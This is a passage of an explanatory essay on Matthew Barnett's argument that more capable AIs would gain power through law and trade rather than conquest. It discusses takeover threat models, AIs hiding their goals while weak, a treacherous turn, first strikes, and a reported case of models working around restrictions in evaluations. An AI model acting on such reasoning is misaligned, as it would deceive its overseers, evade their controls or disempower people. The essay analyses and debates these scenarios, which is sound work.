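# Matthew Barnett's Argument that Humans Can Coexist Peacefully with More Capable AI through Law and Trade

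## The takeover argument and the first alternatives to it (to 2023)

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, argues that AIs more capable than humans would usually do better by working, trading and using the law than by seizing power, even if their goals differed from human goals. Humans in such a world would probably end up rich but no longer in charge. Barnett thinks this could be a good outcome.

Barnett worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks and forecasts trends in AI, and in 2025 co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. He has made much of his case in posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI debate them. The case has three parts, which a reader can accept or reject separately: a prediction about what AIs will choose to do, a proposal to give them legal rights,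 and a value judgement about humans losing power by lawful means.

Much of the dispute depends on what a few terms mean. A misaligned AI, which Barnett usually calls "unaligned", has goals that humans do not share. An AI takeover happens when AIs gain most of the world's power and resources, by any means. It is violent if they use force or break the law, and peaceful if they rely on work, trade, persuasion and legal change. Disempowerment means that humans lose most of their power over the future, whether or not they also become poorer or less safe.

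### The second-species worry

Humans dominate other animals, including many that are stronger, and the usual explanation is that humans think, plan and cooperate better. The survival of gorillas now depends more on what humans decide than on what gorillas do. If people build AIs that surpass humans in these abilities, the AIs would amount to a second intelligent species, and humans could end up in the gorillas' position. Writers on AI risk call this the second-species argument. It does not require AIs to hate humans, since people have wiped out many species simply because they wanted the land.

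*Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* is a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the basic case for worrying about AI. He separates the broad picture that makes people uneasy from the detailed argument, where one can see which claims the conclusion depends on. The second-species analogy belongs to the broad picture. It gives a reason for concern without explaining how humans would lose their position or why AIs would want to take it.

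One of Barnett's main claims is that no single agent has ever won the competition for the whole world, but he concedes that the human conquest of the animal world is a plausible exception. He thinks the comparison is misleading because humanity is not a unified agent, and its power comes mostly from technology accumulated over time and less from raw intelligence. New technology also tends to spread through a society, so its inventors rarely keep the power it brings.

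This reply works better against the fear of a single AI taking over than against the second-species worry. Humans fought and competed with each other the whole time they were displacing other animals, and these divisions did little to help the animals.

In a similar exchange about chess, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, often point out that anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human, even though nobody can predict its moves. Barnett objects that the example assumes most of what it is meant to show. Chess has two players and one winner, and he asks why all humans should count as one player and all AIs as the other, and why one side's gain should be the other's loss. "Winning" could mean that AIs own more than humans do, or it could mean that AIs kill everyone, which would be far worse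 for humans.

Many people also believe that the strong do not bargain with the weak. Humans, for example, take what they want from ants or leave them alone. In a later comment, Barnett responded with the example of mosquitoes. He argued that people would happily give mosquitoes a steady supply of stored blood, from cattle or pigs if need be, if they stopped biting, and that this would cost less than eradicating them. No such deal exists because mosquitoes cannot communicate or make commitments, and Barnett concludes that the usual barrier to trade is a failure of coordination rather than a gap in power.

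The example shows that a vast gap in power need not rule out a bargain. But the bargain may not last, since it depends on extermination remaining more expensive than blood. Barnett responds that it is speculative to expect technology to reduce the cost of extermination much faster than the cost of blood. That is fair, but it is also speculative to expect the two costs to fall together.

### The takeover story in four steps

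The detailed argument fills the gap that the analogy leaves. Barnett, in an outline for a critique of it, broke it into four steps:

1. People develop an AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, whose goals differ so much from human goals that its ideal world would rank very low by human standards.
2. While the AI is weak it hides those goals, because people who knew about them would shut it down.
3. Once the AI is powerful enough, it suddenly strikes and takes over the world.
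4. With nobody left to restrain it, the AI reshapes the universe to suit its own goals, and the result is very bad for humans.

The stock example of such an AI is the paperclip maximizer, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The example is deliberately silly, and is meant to show that a very intelligent AI could have a goal no human would think worth having and still have ordinary reasons to deceive people and gather resources. It would have reason to deceive people who might switch it off, because it could then make no more paperclips. It would also have reason to acquire factories, energy and metal, including metal that people are using, because these would help it make more.

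The move from the second step to the third is usually called the treacherous turn, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI cooperating while it is weak in order to strike later. The third step also requires what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one agent or united group to take over the world against all resistance. Barnett's outline uses this phrase loosely for the whole four-step story. Bostrom's narrower meaning is more useful because an AI could have such an advantage and never use it.

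Barnett summarizes MIRI's version of the takeover argument, though he admits MIRI would dispute the details. In his summary, the AI is a single coherent agent, different in kind from earlier systems. It gains its lead by repeatedly improving its own abilities until it can do almost anything physically possible, so it can take over the world with almost no loss or risk to itself. Its training has left it with goals almost unrelated to those its makers intended, and it kills everyone. Barnett complains that this account yields no predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. As he reads them, several people at MIRI put the chance of doom this century above 80 percent without a global pause on AI development, while he puts it below 20 percent.

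Barnett accepts parts of the takeover argument. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members rank AI among the gravest dangers to humanity. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Barnett (2023) asked them for the best statement of their case so that he could answer it, and set out his own views. He expects AIs to become vastly smarter and more powerful than humans, and eventually able to defeat all of humanity. He expects them to pursue goals, and finds it highly plausible that those goals will differ substantially from human ones. He also sees no strong evidence that deceptive AIs will be an easy problem to solve.

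Barnett doubts that AIs will turn on humans in a sudden violent event, that they will coordinate almost perfectly with each other against humans, and that misaligned AIs would kill everyone. He also doubts that it would take extraordinary effort to keep AI goals from being as alien as a paperclip maximizer's. So he accepts a mild form of the standard story's first step, leaves the second open, and disagrees with the third.

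Part of Barnett's evidence came from the language models of the time. Bostrom had imagined general AIs that behave well in order to build strength. Barnett argued that GPT-4 was fairly general and that such models could explain what an off-switch does, yet they let people shut them down and mostly carried out instructions as intended. Critics answered that Bostrom had predicted good behaviour from weak systems. Barnett replied that this defence works only if the models were pretending, and he did not think they were. He granted that methods that worked for GPT-4 might fail for far more capable systems. That concession matters because the third step concerns AIs strong enough to win, and GPT-4 was far weaker than that.

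### Hanson's case for law over values

If AIs may well end up with different goals, one response is to work harder on their goals, and another is to ask whether and how people with different goals already live together. The economist Robin Hanson took the second approach in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), after two conversations that left him dissatisfied. When he asked his undergraduates what sort of robots they would want in future, most wanted weak ones that were short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. A workshop of about two dozen experts would accept robots of high status and great ability, but most of them thought it very important that the robots have the right values.

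Hanson asks the reader to imagine having to leave home and settle in another country. A sensible emigrant would want a place where people will pay for her skills, good things are cheap, and the law limits theft and violence. Nobody would look for a nation of short, sickly and stupid people, and few would choose by studying surveys of national values. Hanson applies the same reasoning to choosing whom to let in, since capable, law-abiding immigrants make good trading partners whatever they believe.

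Hanson says that values still matter a little on this view. People have reason to dislike newcomers who crowd their favourite hiking trails, and to like newcomers who share their taste in food, since more customers mean more choice. In a democracy, a large group of immigrants might vote to overturn the laws that made the country prosperous, or revolt if they were very unhappy. Hanson expects peace and productivity to outweigh the smaller effects, but voting and revolt are more serious, because newcomers could use them to undo the law that is supposed to make their values unimportant.

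Hanson then applies this reasoning to two periods. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be as able as possible and peaceful enough to be good partners. If robots get what they want mainly through voluntary exchange, it hardly matters what they want. Later, when robots far surpass humans, the situation is more like choosing a country to retire to. Humans will have few skills to sell and will live on what they own, so they will need robots that respect their property. In a very rich universe, he writes, their "retirement income" should buy "a comfortable if not central place".

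Hanson's case for the later period depends on a condition he states himself, that the robots keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves. A retiree abroad is fairly safe because the locals depend on the same courts and property titles, and robbing foreigners would damage something they need. Robots that could apply one law to each other and a worse one to humans would not have that reason for restraint. The post does not explain why they could not do this.

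Hanson's readers found other weak points. One asked why people who could build robots to obey the law would stop there, when they could presumably build in other good values too. Another asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and argued that law protects people only where many rival powers keep each other in check, so any such law must include ways to stop one power from taking over. *Just whose side are you on, robo-traitor?* (2009), a blog post, sarcastically proposed compulsory robot sensitivity training for the students' supposed prejudice, and noted how often popular stories, from Frankenstein's monster to the Terminator, feature creations that are hostile to humans.

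Barnett's alternative to the four-step story closely follows Hanson's reasoning. He keeps the first two steps, so the AIs still have different goals and reason to hide them early on. Instead of striking, however, they go on compromising, trading and acting within a system of laws indefinitely, much as humans do now. Because those laws would develop from present institutions, humans would probably keep substantial legal rights and perhaps a great deal of wealth from their investments, even if they became weak compared with the AIs. Barnett argues that the costs and benefits would favor this arrangement over conquest because war is wasteful and risky.

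### Two comments from 2023

In May 2023, Barnett posted a bleaker account of a future run by AIs. He called it his "modal tale of AI doom", meaning the bad outcome he considered most likely. In this scenario, AI improves step by step, and advanced AI and robots go from producing 10 percent of economic output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. Human labour loses most of its value, and people retire, keeping their titles but ceding real power to AIs. At first almost all the AIs are content to work for humans, although their values are slightly misaligned. Those values then drift under competitive pressure and cultural change, until the AIs decide to stop listening to humans. Humans end up disempowered or extinct, possibly within decades or even years.

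Barnett stressed that this scenario, which involves no treacherous turn, could happen with near-perfect alignment and without deception. He called it somewhat likely and "very bad". His main reason for hope was that, without deception, people could ask AIs to foresee the problem and suggest remedies. But there might be no remedy, or people might ignore the advice or fail to act on it together.

One commenter asked why AIs that cared about serving humans would let their own values drift when they could notice the change and correct it. Barnett replied that people do not prevent drift in their own societies, partly because doing so would mean violating rights such as free speech, partly because each small change looks harmless, and partly because many regard the change as moral progress. The commenter answered that most of these obstacles are weaker for AIs, whose designers can choose how they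 are built and monitor what they read. Barnett had already acknowledged that people might accept harsher controls on AIs than on each other, which he found somewhat reassuring. But he also worried that people would keep creating cheap new AIs for particular jobs and leave the rest of civilization to deal with the long-term harm. The drift in the tale is therefore far from certain, and it depends on competition leaving too little time or money for monitoring.

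Another commenter asked why the AIs would not colonize the universe instead. Barnett answered that they could, but that it mattered whether they did so in the service of human preferences. If humans controlled a hundred-thousandth of one percent of the universe, and survived only because a small minority of AIs paid to preserve them like an endangered species, he would count that as disempowerment. He was much less worried about this than about extinction, but said he would still rather humanity not be like a pet in a zoo.

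In the other comment, also from 2023, Barnett wrote that the term "AI takeover" is ambiguous because it brings to mind a violent revolution but also covers benign cases in which AIs receive legal rights and "get hired to run our society fair and square". He thought a peaceful takeover of that sort would be good.

In both comments, AIs come to run the world without having to fight for it. In the May comment, people hand power to AIs that are supposed to obey them, and the AIs later stop obeying. Barnett called this future very bad. In the shorter comment, AIs have rights and gain their position by being hired. He called this future good but did not describe what happens afterwards. By December, he thought a benign takeover was very likely even if people succeed in aligning AIs.

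A critic quoted the May comment against Barnett in 2025. Barnett replied that he still largely agreed with it, but had worded it poorly and should have said which kind of disempowerment he meant.

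## Why an AI might prefer trade to conquest (the case made by 2024, and its critics)

By 2024 Barnett had developed the idea of a peaceful alternative into an argument that an AI pursuing only its own ends will usually get more of what it wants by earning it than by fighting for it. The argument does not require AIs to be kind, weak or fond of humans.

### Two senses of "aligned"

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. Barnett points out that an AI could fit this definition for two different reasons. It might share the operator's values, or it might have made a deal with the operator and expect something in return.

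Barnett's example of a deal is a human paying a paperclip maximizer to do a job. The AI does the work properly and spends its wages on paperclips. Both are better off, and nobody has had to teach the AI to care about anything else. Getting an AI to share human values is much harder, at least if slight errors in its values lead to enormous losses once a powerful AI pursues them as hard as it can. Barnett thinks people disagree about how hard alignment is partly because they disagree about whether it requires shared values. Those who expect superhuman AIs to have no more use for trading with humans than humans have for trading with ants conclude that it does.

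Alignment by trade lasts only while trade is the AI's best option. The employed paperclip maximizer has no loyalty to its employer and would steal from it if that bought more paperclips at an acceptable risk. Barnett therefore has to show that conquest would usually serve an AI worse than trade.

### Earning or seizing

In July 2024 Barnett summarized his case in a comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). An AI could try to take over the world by force, or it could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy "a gargantuan number of paperclips". Its choice would depend on both whether it could win a war and how much more it would gain from war than from the lawful route.

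Barnett expects an AI to do better by lawful means than by conquest, partly because he expects power to be spread over many AIs. Wealth among people, power among nations and revenue among firms are all very unequal, yet one agent rarely holds more than 80 percent. An AI bent on conquest would therefore face other AIs, including some that care nothing for humans but would be worse off if it won. War also uses up resources, and a plot can leak, especially if it needs many allies. Finally, Barnett argues that if humans are too weak to pose a threat, an AI has little to gain by beating them, even though it may be easy.

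The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not Barnett's. Suppose a takeover has a 0.75 chance of success, destroys 5 percent of all resources, and leaves the AI with the rest if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The lawful route brings 60 percent of resources for certain. If an AI values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, the takeover is worth 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.71, and the lawful route 0.60, so the AI attacks. If it instead values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before, the takeover is worth 0.75 × √0.95, or about 0.73, and the lawful route √0.60, or about 0.77, so the AI trades.

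| How the AI values resources | Takeover | Lawful route yielding 60% | Lawful route yielding 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.999 |
| By their square root | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.9995 |

Barnett says that trade and diplomacy suit agents with "at least some degree of risk-aversion", such as the square-root AI. The paperclip maximizer is not risk-averse, since it values the last paperclip as much as the first. But even this linear AI would trade if the lawful route yielded 99.9 percent of everything. It would trade even if it were certain to win a war, because the war would destroy 5 percent of everything and trade would give up only 0.1 percent. In this example, peace is most secure when the AI expects to get nearly everything lawfully.

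One reader of Barnett's outline objected that the losses from war may be trivial compared with the gains. If an AI could build Dyson spheres, structures that capture most of a star's energy, the damage from a war on Earth and fifty years of rebuilding might matter little to it. The reader added that even weak humans are an indirect threat, since they can build new AIs with different goals. Barnett's best answer is that other AIs would fight back too, which would make the war destructive and risky for the attacker. The case for trade then depends much more on power being widely spread than on war being wasteful.

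Barnett also argues that if powerful agents with different values always had reason to seize the world, history should contain far more attempts than it does. He notes that almost nobody fully shares his own values, yet the rest of humanity has not violently disempowered him. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the case for fearing takeover predicts an attack only when an agent can overpower everyone else at little risk, and no person has ever been able to do that.

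An April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, his page of short posts, offers a better comparison, with genetically engineered humans. They would presumably become smarter than everyone else in time, and better at persuasion and deceit, but Barnett expects them to work within existing institutions. Elsewhere he notes that most people agree with him about this case, and that those worried about AI say it differs because engineered humans would share human values. He answers that in the standard economic models of war, the cost of fighting keeps the peace, whatever the two sides value.

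### Fearon's bargaining model

The political scientist James Fearon set out the best known of these models in 1995, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to AI. Two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources of size 1. If they fight, A wins with chance p, the winner takes everything, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the pot. War is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. These add up to 1 − d, so the two sides have an extra d to share if they don't fight.

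If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, each can expect an average of 40% of the original total from fighting. Both would do better with any division that gives each side between 40% and 60%, which is called the bargaining range. This range exists whatever the two sides plan to do with the resources, which is why Barnett thinks the model carries over to misaligned AIs.

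Goldstein and Barnett disagree about whether bargaining models still apply when AIs are much more powerful than humans. Goldstein confines his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power, and says that such models do not apply to humans who step on anthills. Barnett holds that they apply even when the difference in power is large. He is right that a bargaining range remains, but it can become very small. Suppose an AI would win a war with probability p, at a cost to itself of a, measured as a share of the disputed resources. War is worth p − a to the AI, so humans can keep at most 1 − p + a. With p = 0.99 and a = 0.01, that is 2 percent. An AI with the square-root preferences described above would concede about 3 percent. The harm a war would do to humans only makes them willing to settle for less, without raising the maximum they can keep.

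*Agenda*, a proposal for infrastructure to trade with partially misaligned AIs, gives a starker example. An AI tells humanity that it could almost certainly take over but would rather not run the risk, and asks for 99.9 percent of the reachable universe. *Agenda* treats keeping the remaining 0.1 percent as far better than a fight humans would probably lose, and being left with so little as a sign that alignment has already failed catastrophically.

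### How much humans would keep

A later critic of Barnett accepted that an AI would probably negotiate, but argued that the settlement might still leave humans too little to live on. In the early years, all the useful resources are on Earth. An AI that wants to spread through an expanding universe permanently loses access to some of it with every delay, so it would want those resources most just when humans need them.

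The critic estimated that housing everyone at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take over 5 percent of the world's land. At that density, about 8.2 billion people would need 6.3 million square kilometres, which is roughly 4 percent of all land or 6 percent of habitable land. Farming needs far more space and now occupies about 44 percent of habitable land. Humans could ask for more by threatening to destroy resources, but the critic doubted that the threat would be big enough even with every nuclear weapon on Earth.

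Barnett has suggested that humans could be well off with a tiny share, and the critic takes 0.01 percent as a starting figure. This is more reasonable as a share of everything an AI could eventually reach in space than as a share of today's farmland, which would be absurd. Earth is a minute part of what the AI could reach, so the AI would mainly lose time by leaving the planet to humans.

Two of the critics' objections are in tension. An AI patient enough to disregard fifty years of rebuilding after a war could also wait while humans keep their farms. If it is racing rivals and cannot wait, it would lose a lot from a war that sets it back. Neither case guarantees a generous settlement, since an AI could consider both war and sharing with humans minor losses and still choose the smaller one. But it is harder than the critics suggest to imagine an AI that would lose almost nothing by going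 to war and too much by letting humans survive.

### Why bargains fail

Wars happen even though, in the model, both sides would do better without them. Goldstein takes two main explanations from Fearon and the writers who followed him. Sometimes the sides disagree about who would win, and sometimes they cannot trust each other to keep the deal. *The Puzzle of War* adds irrational leaders and unreasonable preferences.

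In an exchange with Barnett, a commenter gave a numerical example of the first problem. Suppose the AIs think they have a 99 percent chance of winning a war, while humans put their own chances at 50 percent. Ignoring losses from war, the AIs will insist on 99 percent of the pot and the humans on 50 percent. Those demands add up to 149 percent, so no division satisfies both sides unless their expected losses from war total at least 49 percent of the pot. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs, because test scores are a poor guide to who would win a war, nobody has seen the weapons in use, and both sides would have reason to bluff.

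Barnett accepted that a war of this kind was plausible, perhaps with a chance above 10 percent, but not that it was the default. Human wars involve irrationality on both sides, yet at any given time most people are not in a war zone. He saw no reason why replacing one irrational side with a rational one should make matters worse. The commenter replied that people have a long record of fighting each other, which helps them judge their chances, but no record of fighting AIs. This is a good reply because the bargain depends on the two sides making similar estimates of their chances, and greater rationality on one side does not ensure that.

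The problem of trust is more serious, because AIs are getting stronger. Suppose, again for illustration, that the AIs would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war today and a 90 percent chance in ten years. Whatever the AIs promise now, humans who make peace can expect a demand for about 90 percent of everything later. If humans fight now, they have a 70 percent chance of keeping everything. Humans therefore have a reason to attack or shut down the AIs early, and AIs that foresee this have a reason to strike first. Goldstein's historical example is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop a rival from growing stronger.

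Some possible compromises would change who is stronger. Agreeing to an off-switch would immediately weaken an AI, while being allowed to improve itself a little would strengthen it. Goldstein sees no obvious middle ground in either dispute. But he cites a 1996 argument by Fearon that helps Barnett's case, which is that rational sides can often keep the peace by bargaining as they go if power shifts continuously. Sudden jumps in ability are more dangerous. Goldstein also notes that a rising power with a good trading relationship has less reason to demand new terms.

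The researcher Lukas Finnveden raised a version of the problem in which the AIs are the side about to lose power. Humans hold most of the world's wealth and power today, and with help from powerful AI, they might quickly learn to build AIs that are reliably on their side. Misaligned AIs that gained a big advantage might therefore suspect that it was temporary and they had to use it fast. They would have little time to negotiate a huge transfer of power, and they would lose the element of surprise if they tried. Another commenter added that the argument holds even if humans never solve alignment, as long as today's AIs expect the next generation to have different goals.

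Barnett first replied that this assumed a united bloc of misaligned AIs, which he had already argued against. When Finnveden pressed him, he agreed that the problem was real and said he found it significantly stronger than the usual arguments for a sudden, violent takeover. He still thought that existing institutions were probably flexible enough to cope, and that AIs in this position might do better to campaign for their own rights. But the critic who worried about farmland reports him as seeing no good reason to expect commitment problems between humans and AIs, which is hard to reconcile with his answer to Finnveden. The critic tentatively suggested a dead man's switch that would destroy resources if the AI broke its word. This could make cheating less attractive, provided the AI did not later become able to disarm it.

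### Whether AIs would compete or combine

If AIs formed a single bloc, most of the opponents that Barnett expects a conquering AI to face would disappear. Some people think AIs will coordinate so well that they effectively merge. Barnett replies in his outline that the ability to coordinate will improve gradually, so people would see power becoming concentrated and could pull back. Others expect the AIs to be copies of one another. He answers that rival companies will train different models and customize them in different ways, and that even exact copies may each care about themselves. To keep shared grievances from uniting AIs, he would remove the grievances, for instance by giving AIs legal rights.

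A commenter pointed out that engineers already merge AI models by combining their parameters. Barnett replied that he meant two agents becoming one that pursues a blend of both their goals. The commenter then asked why current AIs' inability to do this was evidence about future ones. It is not much evidence, because current AIs have few lasting goals of their own to merge.

Barnett's fallback argument is that perfect coordination, if it ever comes, will come after humans have handed over control, and that "our smarter descendants" can deal with it. When the commenter asked how he knew a solution would exist by then, Barnett admitted that he did not. He thought that when a problem is neither imminent nor clearly inevitable, it is usually better to become more intelligent than to stop and wait. That is reasonable unless greater intelligence makes the problem worse, which the commenter worried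 might be true here.

Progress could also be gradual everywhere and still leave one developer far ahead. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to. Barnett's figures on wealth and revenue describe a world that changes slowly enough for competitors to catch up, so they are weaker evidence about a world changing that fast.

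### Neanderthals and colonies

Erich Grunewald, replying to Barnett's July 2024 summary, observed that every part of the argument also applied to early humans and Neanderthals. Humans had much to lose from violence, the Neanderthals had every reason to fight back, no single human was in charge, and humans often fought one another. The Neanderthals died out anyway, largely because of human activity. Grunewald added that AIs might likewise compete with people for land and energy, and that their population might grow much faster.

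Barnett accepted that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one, but he rejected the claim that this happens by default unless the more intelligent side shares the other's values. He also doubted that Neanderthals were less intelligent than modern humans. His distinction between "sometimes" and "by default" is fair, because one extinction cannot establish a general rule. But the Neanderthal example shows that divided, quarrelling agents can displace another population without any of them planning to conquer the world. Barnett's comparison between two deliberate plans leaves out that possibility.

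One commenter raised the same worry using European colonization, remarking that Spain could conquer the New World while squabbling with England. Barnett replied that colonization was closer to a war between independent societies with separate legal systems and little shared history, whereas AIs would inherit human laws and institutions. He also suspected that colonizing Africa was not very profitable for Europeans, and that modern trade is better even for selfish reasons. If he is right about the profits, the example counts partly against him, because Europeans colonized Africa anyway. His point about shared law is stronger, though it depends on AIs continuing to need the laws they inherit.

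### Barnett's odds and the evidence of 2026

Barnett has given probabilities for several different events. In his outline he put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within about 50 years at perhaps 10 percent, and thought it might be significantly higher in the very long run. He later told the critic who worried about farmland that, if AI transforms the economy this century, there is about a 5 percent chance of misaligned AI directly causing human extinction. Unlike the first figure, this one excludes takeovers that leave humans alive. He put the chance that all intelligent life dies out this century at about 1 percent, which is lower because AIs that wiped out humanity would themselves be intelligent life.

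Several readers objected to the 50-year limit. They argued that if AIs think and act far faster than people, 50 calendar years might hold as many wars and revolutions as several thousand years did before. Barnett answered that, as far as he recalled, wars had not become more frequent as economies grew. He also expected AIs doing the hardest work to sacrifice speed for quality, and so to think at closer to human pace. One of the readers replied that past growth never made anyone think ten times faster, so the historical record has little bearing on the question.

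Barnett's argument needs changes gradual enough for people to notice and respond to, and recent evidence casts doubt on that. He did not assume that progress would be slow. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for US economic growth above 5 percent a year was between 2035 and 2040. But the evaluator METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), reported rapid growth in the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AIs complete half the time. Measured by how long a skilled human would need, that length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Progress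 this fast can still be smooth, but a developer one year ahead would have a very large lead, and people would have months to react where Barnett's outline seems to allow years. There is also new evidence that AIs do not always keep to permitted routes. Anthropic, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, though it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. None of this resembles an attempt to seize power. But Barnett's comparison is about an AI that weighs the penalties for a very large crime, so it does not show that an AI that may not be weighing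 penalties at all would avoid small violations.

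## Whether a lawful transfer of power is a loss of control (from 2024)

Even if AIs would rather earn power than seize it, humans could still end up with very little of it. In 2024 Barnett asked Joe Carlsmith whether that would be bad. He imagined a future in which AIs receive legal rights and then gradually and lawfully gain most of the wealth, political power and social status. These AIs are sentient and extremely competent, and most of them have alien goals. Most humans regard them as people, and they can hold office and write laws. Humans survive and thrive, and many upload their minds to computers and stop calling themselves human.

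Barnett asked whether this was an AI takeover and a bad one, whether the AIs were aligned, whether the humans were disempowered, and whether the outcome was good for humanity. He said he asked because people use these words to mean very different things.

### Two tests for a bad takeover

Carlsmith defined an AI takeover as any scenario in which AIs that do not descend from human minds end up with most of the power or resources. This definition does not count uploaded humans as AIs, so he first wanted to know how much power they would hold. If AIs held most of the power, he would call the scenario a takeover and say that humans had been disempowered, even if their lives were excellent.

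Carlsmith called a takeover bad if the AIs strongly violated the norms humans now use to cooperate, for instance through violence or crime, or if the resulting future had very little value. He therefore could not judge Barnett's scenario without knowing whether achieving the AIs' strange goals would produce anything worthwhile. If it would not, he would call the takeover bad and the AIs misaligned, even though they had never broken a law.

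Carlsmith was willing to revise this last verdict. He said that Barnett's questions had him leaning towards using "misaligned", in this context, only for AIs that seek power uncooperatively, and towards judging takeovers only by how the AIs gain power.

| Route to power | Resulting future | Carlsmith's first definitions | The revision he considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Valuable | Takeover, not bad | Takeover, not bad |
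| Lawful | Nearly worthless | Bad takeover | Takeover, not bad |
| Violent or criminal | Valuable | Bad takeover | Bad takeover |
| Violent or criminal | Nearly worthless | Bad takeover | Bad takeover |

The revision reclassifies only a lawful takeover that leads to a nearly worthless future. It would make the terms clearer, but people would have just as much reason to prevent that future whatever they called the takeover.

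### Humanoid robots and a crèche of babies

In July 2024, in the comments on Carlsmith's post about AI power-seeking, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt told Barnett that the advantages of a peaceful takeover were little comfort to anyone who feared all takeovers. Barnett replied that peaceful takeovers seemed much better than violent ones and "not very bad by themselves". But he granted that AIs could obey every reasonable law and still produce a future worth almost nothing. His example was a civilization spanning galaxies with no sentient beings except perhaps some irrelevant humans on Earth.

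Barnett thought this unlikely. He expected sentient artificial life to succeed sentient biological life and to be at least as rich and sophisticated. He argued that people approve of humanity's rise to dominance because they identify with the human tribe, and that they could equally identify with a "sapient tribe" that includes AIs.

Cotton-Barratt agreed that a world run largely by AIs would probably be desirable, but he thought some such worlds would be better than others and that humans should take responsibility for which one they create. He also feared that AIs in power might decide humans used too many resources, reduce their rights by legitimate means and then cull them, leaving a small population in something like a nature reserve. He admitted that tribal loyalty to humans might explain part of his distaste, but not all of it.

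Barnett answered with a thought experiment about robots that behave and feel happiness and pain exactly as humans do, but are made of silicon and look like robots. He saw no reason to object if these robots lawfully acquired most of the world's wealth, although humans would technically be disempowered. Anyone who fears a peaceful takeover by other AIs should therefore be able to name a morally relevant difference between those AIs and these robots.

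Barnett considered and rejected two candidates. The first is that the robots would never kill humans. He replied that humans have committed genocide against other humans, so the robots offer no guarantee either. The second is that the robots would share human values. He replied that groups of humans, such as China and the United States, often have very different values.

The thought experiment makes a good case that an AI being made of silicon is not in itself a reason for alarm. It is less effective against the fear that AIs will have strange goals, because Barnett's robots want the kinds of things humans want. Disagreements between Chinese and American people are a poor guide to how far an AI's goals could depart from anything humans consider worthwhile.

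Cotton-Barratt accepted that the robots, and various other AIs, should be free to grow rich lawfully, but he was thinking about the duties of the people who make them. He imagined a large crèche of babies who, according to an oracle, will be extremely influential. He argued that if upbringing can affect character, people should take more than the usual care in raising these babies. Someone can therefore support full rights for existing AIs and still think it matters a great deal which AIs people create.

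### Lawful but not voluntary

Another commenter on Carlsmith's post argued that a takeover could be lawful and peaceful without being voluntary, and gave two deliberately extreme examples. In one, AIs devise an ideology as contagious as communism and Christianity combined, and people worship the AIs and accept starvation to support the robot economy. In the other, AIs bribe politicians to legalize heat pollution and then cover the ocean floor with self-replicating factories, which boil the oceans and kill everyone except the people they bribed.

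Barnett responded to the first example by saying that it is very hard to tell honest persuasion from propaganda in speculative futures, and that most realistic cases would fall in between. He said he would consider the second example both violent and unlawful, unless bribery were legal and nobody tried to stop the AIs. The commenter then replaced the bribes with legal lobbying, and pointed out that people do not call coal companies violent even though their pollution contributes to floods.

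By January 2025, Barnett was writing that a takeover would not count as peaceful if AIs heated the atmosphere until humans died, stole all of humanity's wealth, or subverted the legal system so completely that humans lost all their rights. This definition excludes the boiled oceans more directly than his earlier one, and it probably excludes the worst versions of Cotton-Barratt's cull. But it also makes "peaceful" depend partly on the outcome. If a takeover that ruins humans is by definition not peaceful, it is no surprise that peaceful takeovers leave humans fairly well off. Barnett still has to show that a lawful process would be likely to stay peaceful in his sense, and his incentive argument about war barely addresses AIs that can change the law.

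Consent also came up in the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett's December 2024 post proposing legal rights for AIs. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on ways to keep untrusted AIs under control, said that developing AI might be acceptable despite a substantial risk of violent disempowerment if people broadly consented to that risk in exchange for the benefits, but he doubted that they had. Barnett answered that consent makes sense for individuals but much less for whole societies, since nobody asked society to approve agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, and that he preferred to compare costs and benefits.

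Greenblatt then imagined 100 randomly chosen English speakers who spend several months questioning experts about how fast AI should advance. Barnett guessed that they would choose roughly the current pace, perhaps slightly slower and with more regulation. He doubted that even a vote for a pause would change his mind. He thought several months of study was too short, and that people's opinions on policy are a poor guide to what they want for their own lives.

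This weakens a distinction Barnett later drew. In 2025 he described the acceptable kind of disempowerment as voluntary, with humans willingly transferring power to AIs. If a society cannot meaningfully consent, "voluntary" can only mean that people freely chose each sale, AI hire and vote, and millions of such choices can still produce a result that most of those people would have rejected.

### Immigration and invasion

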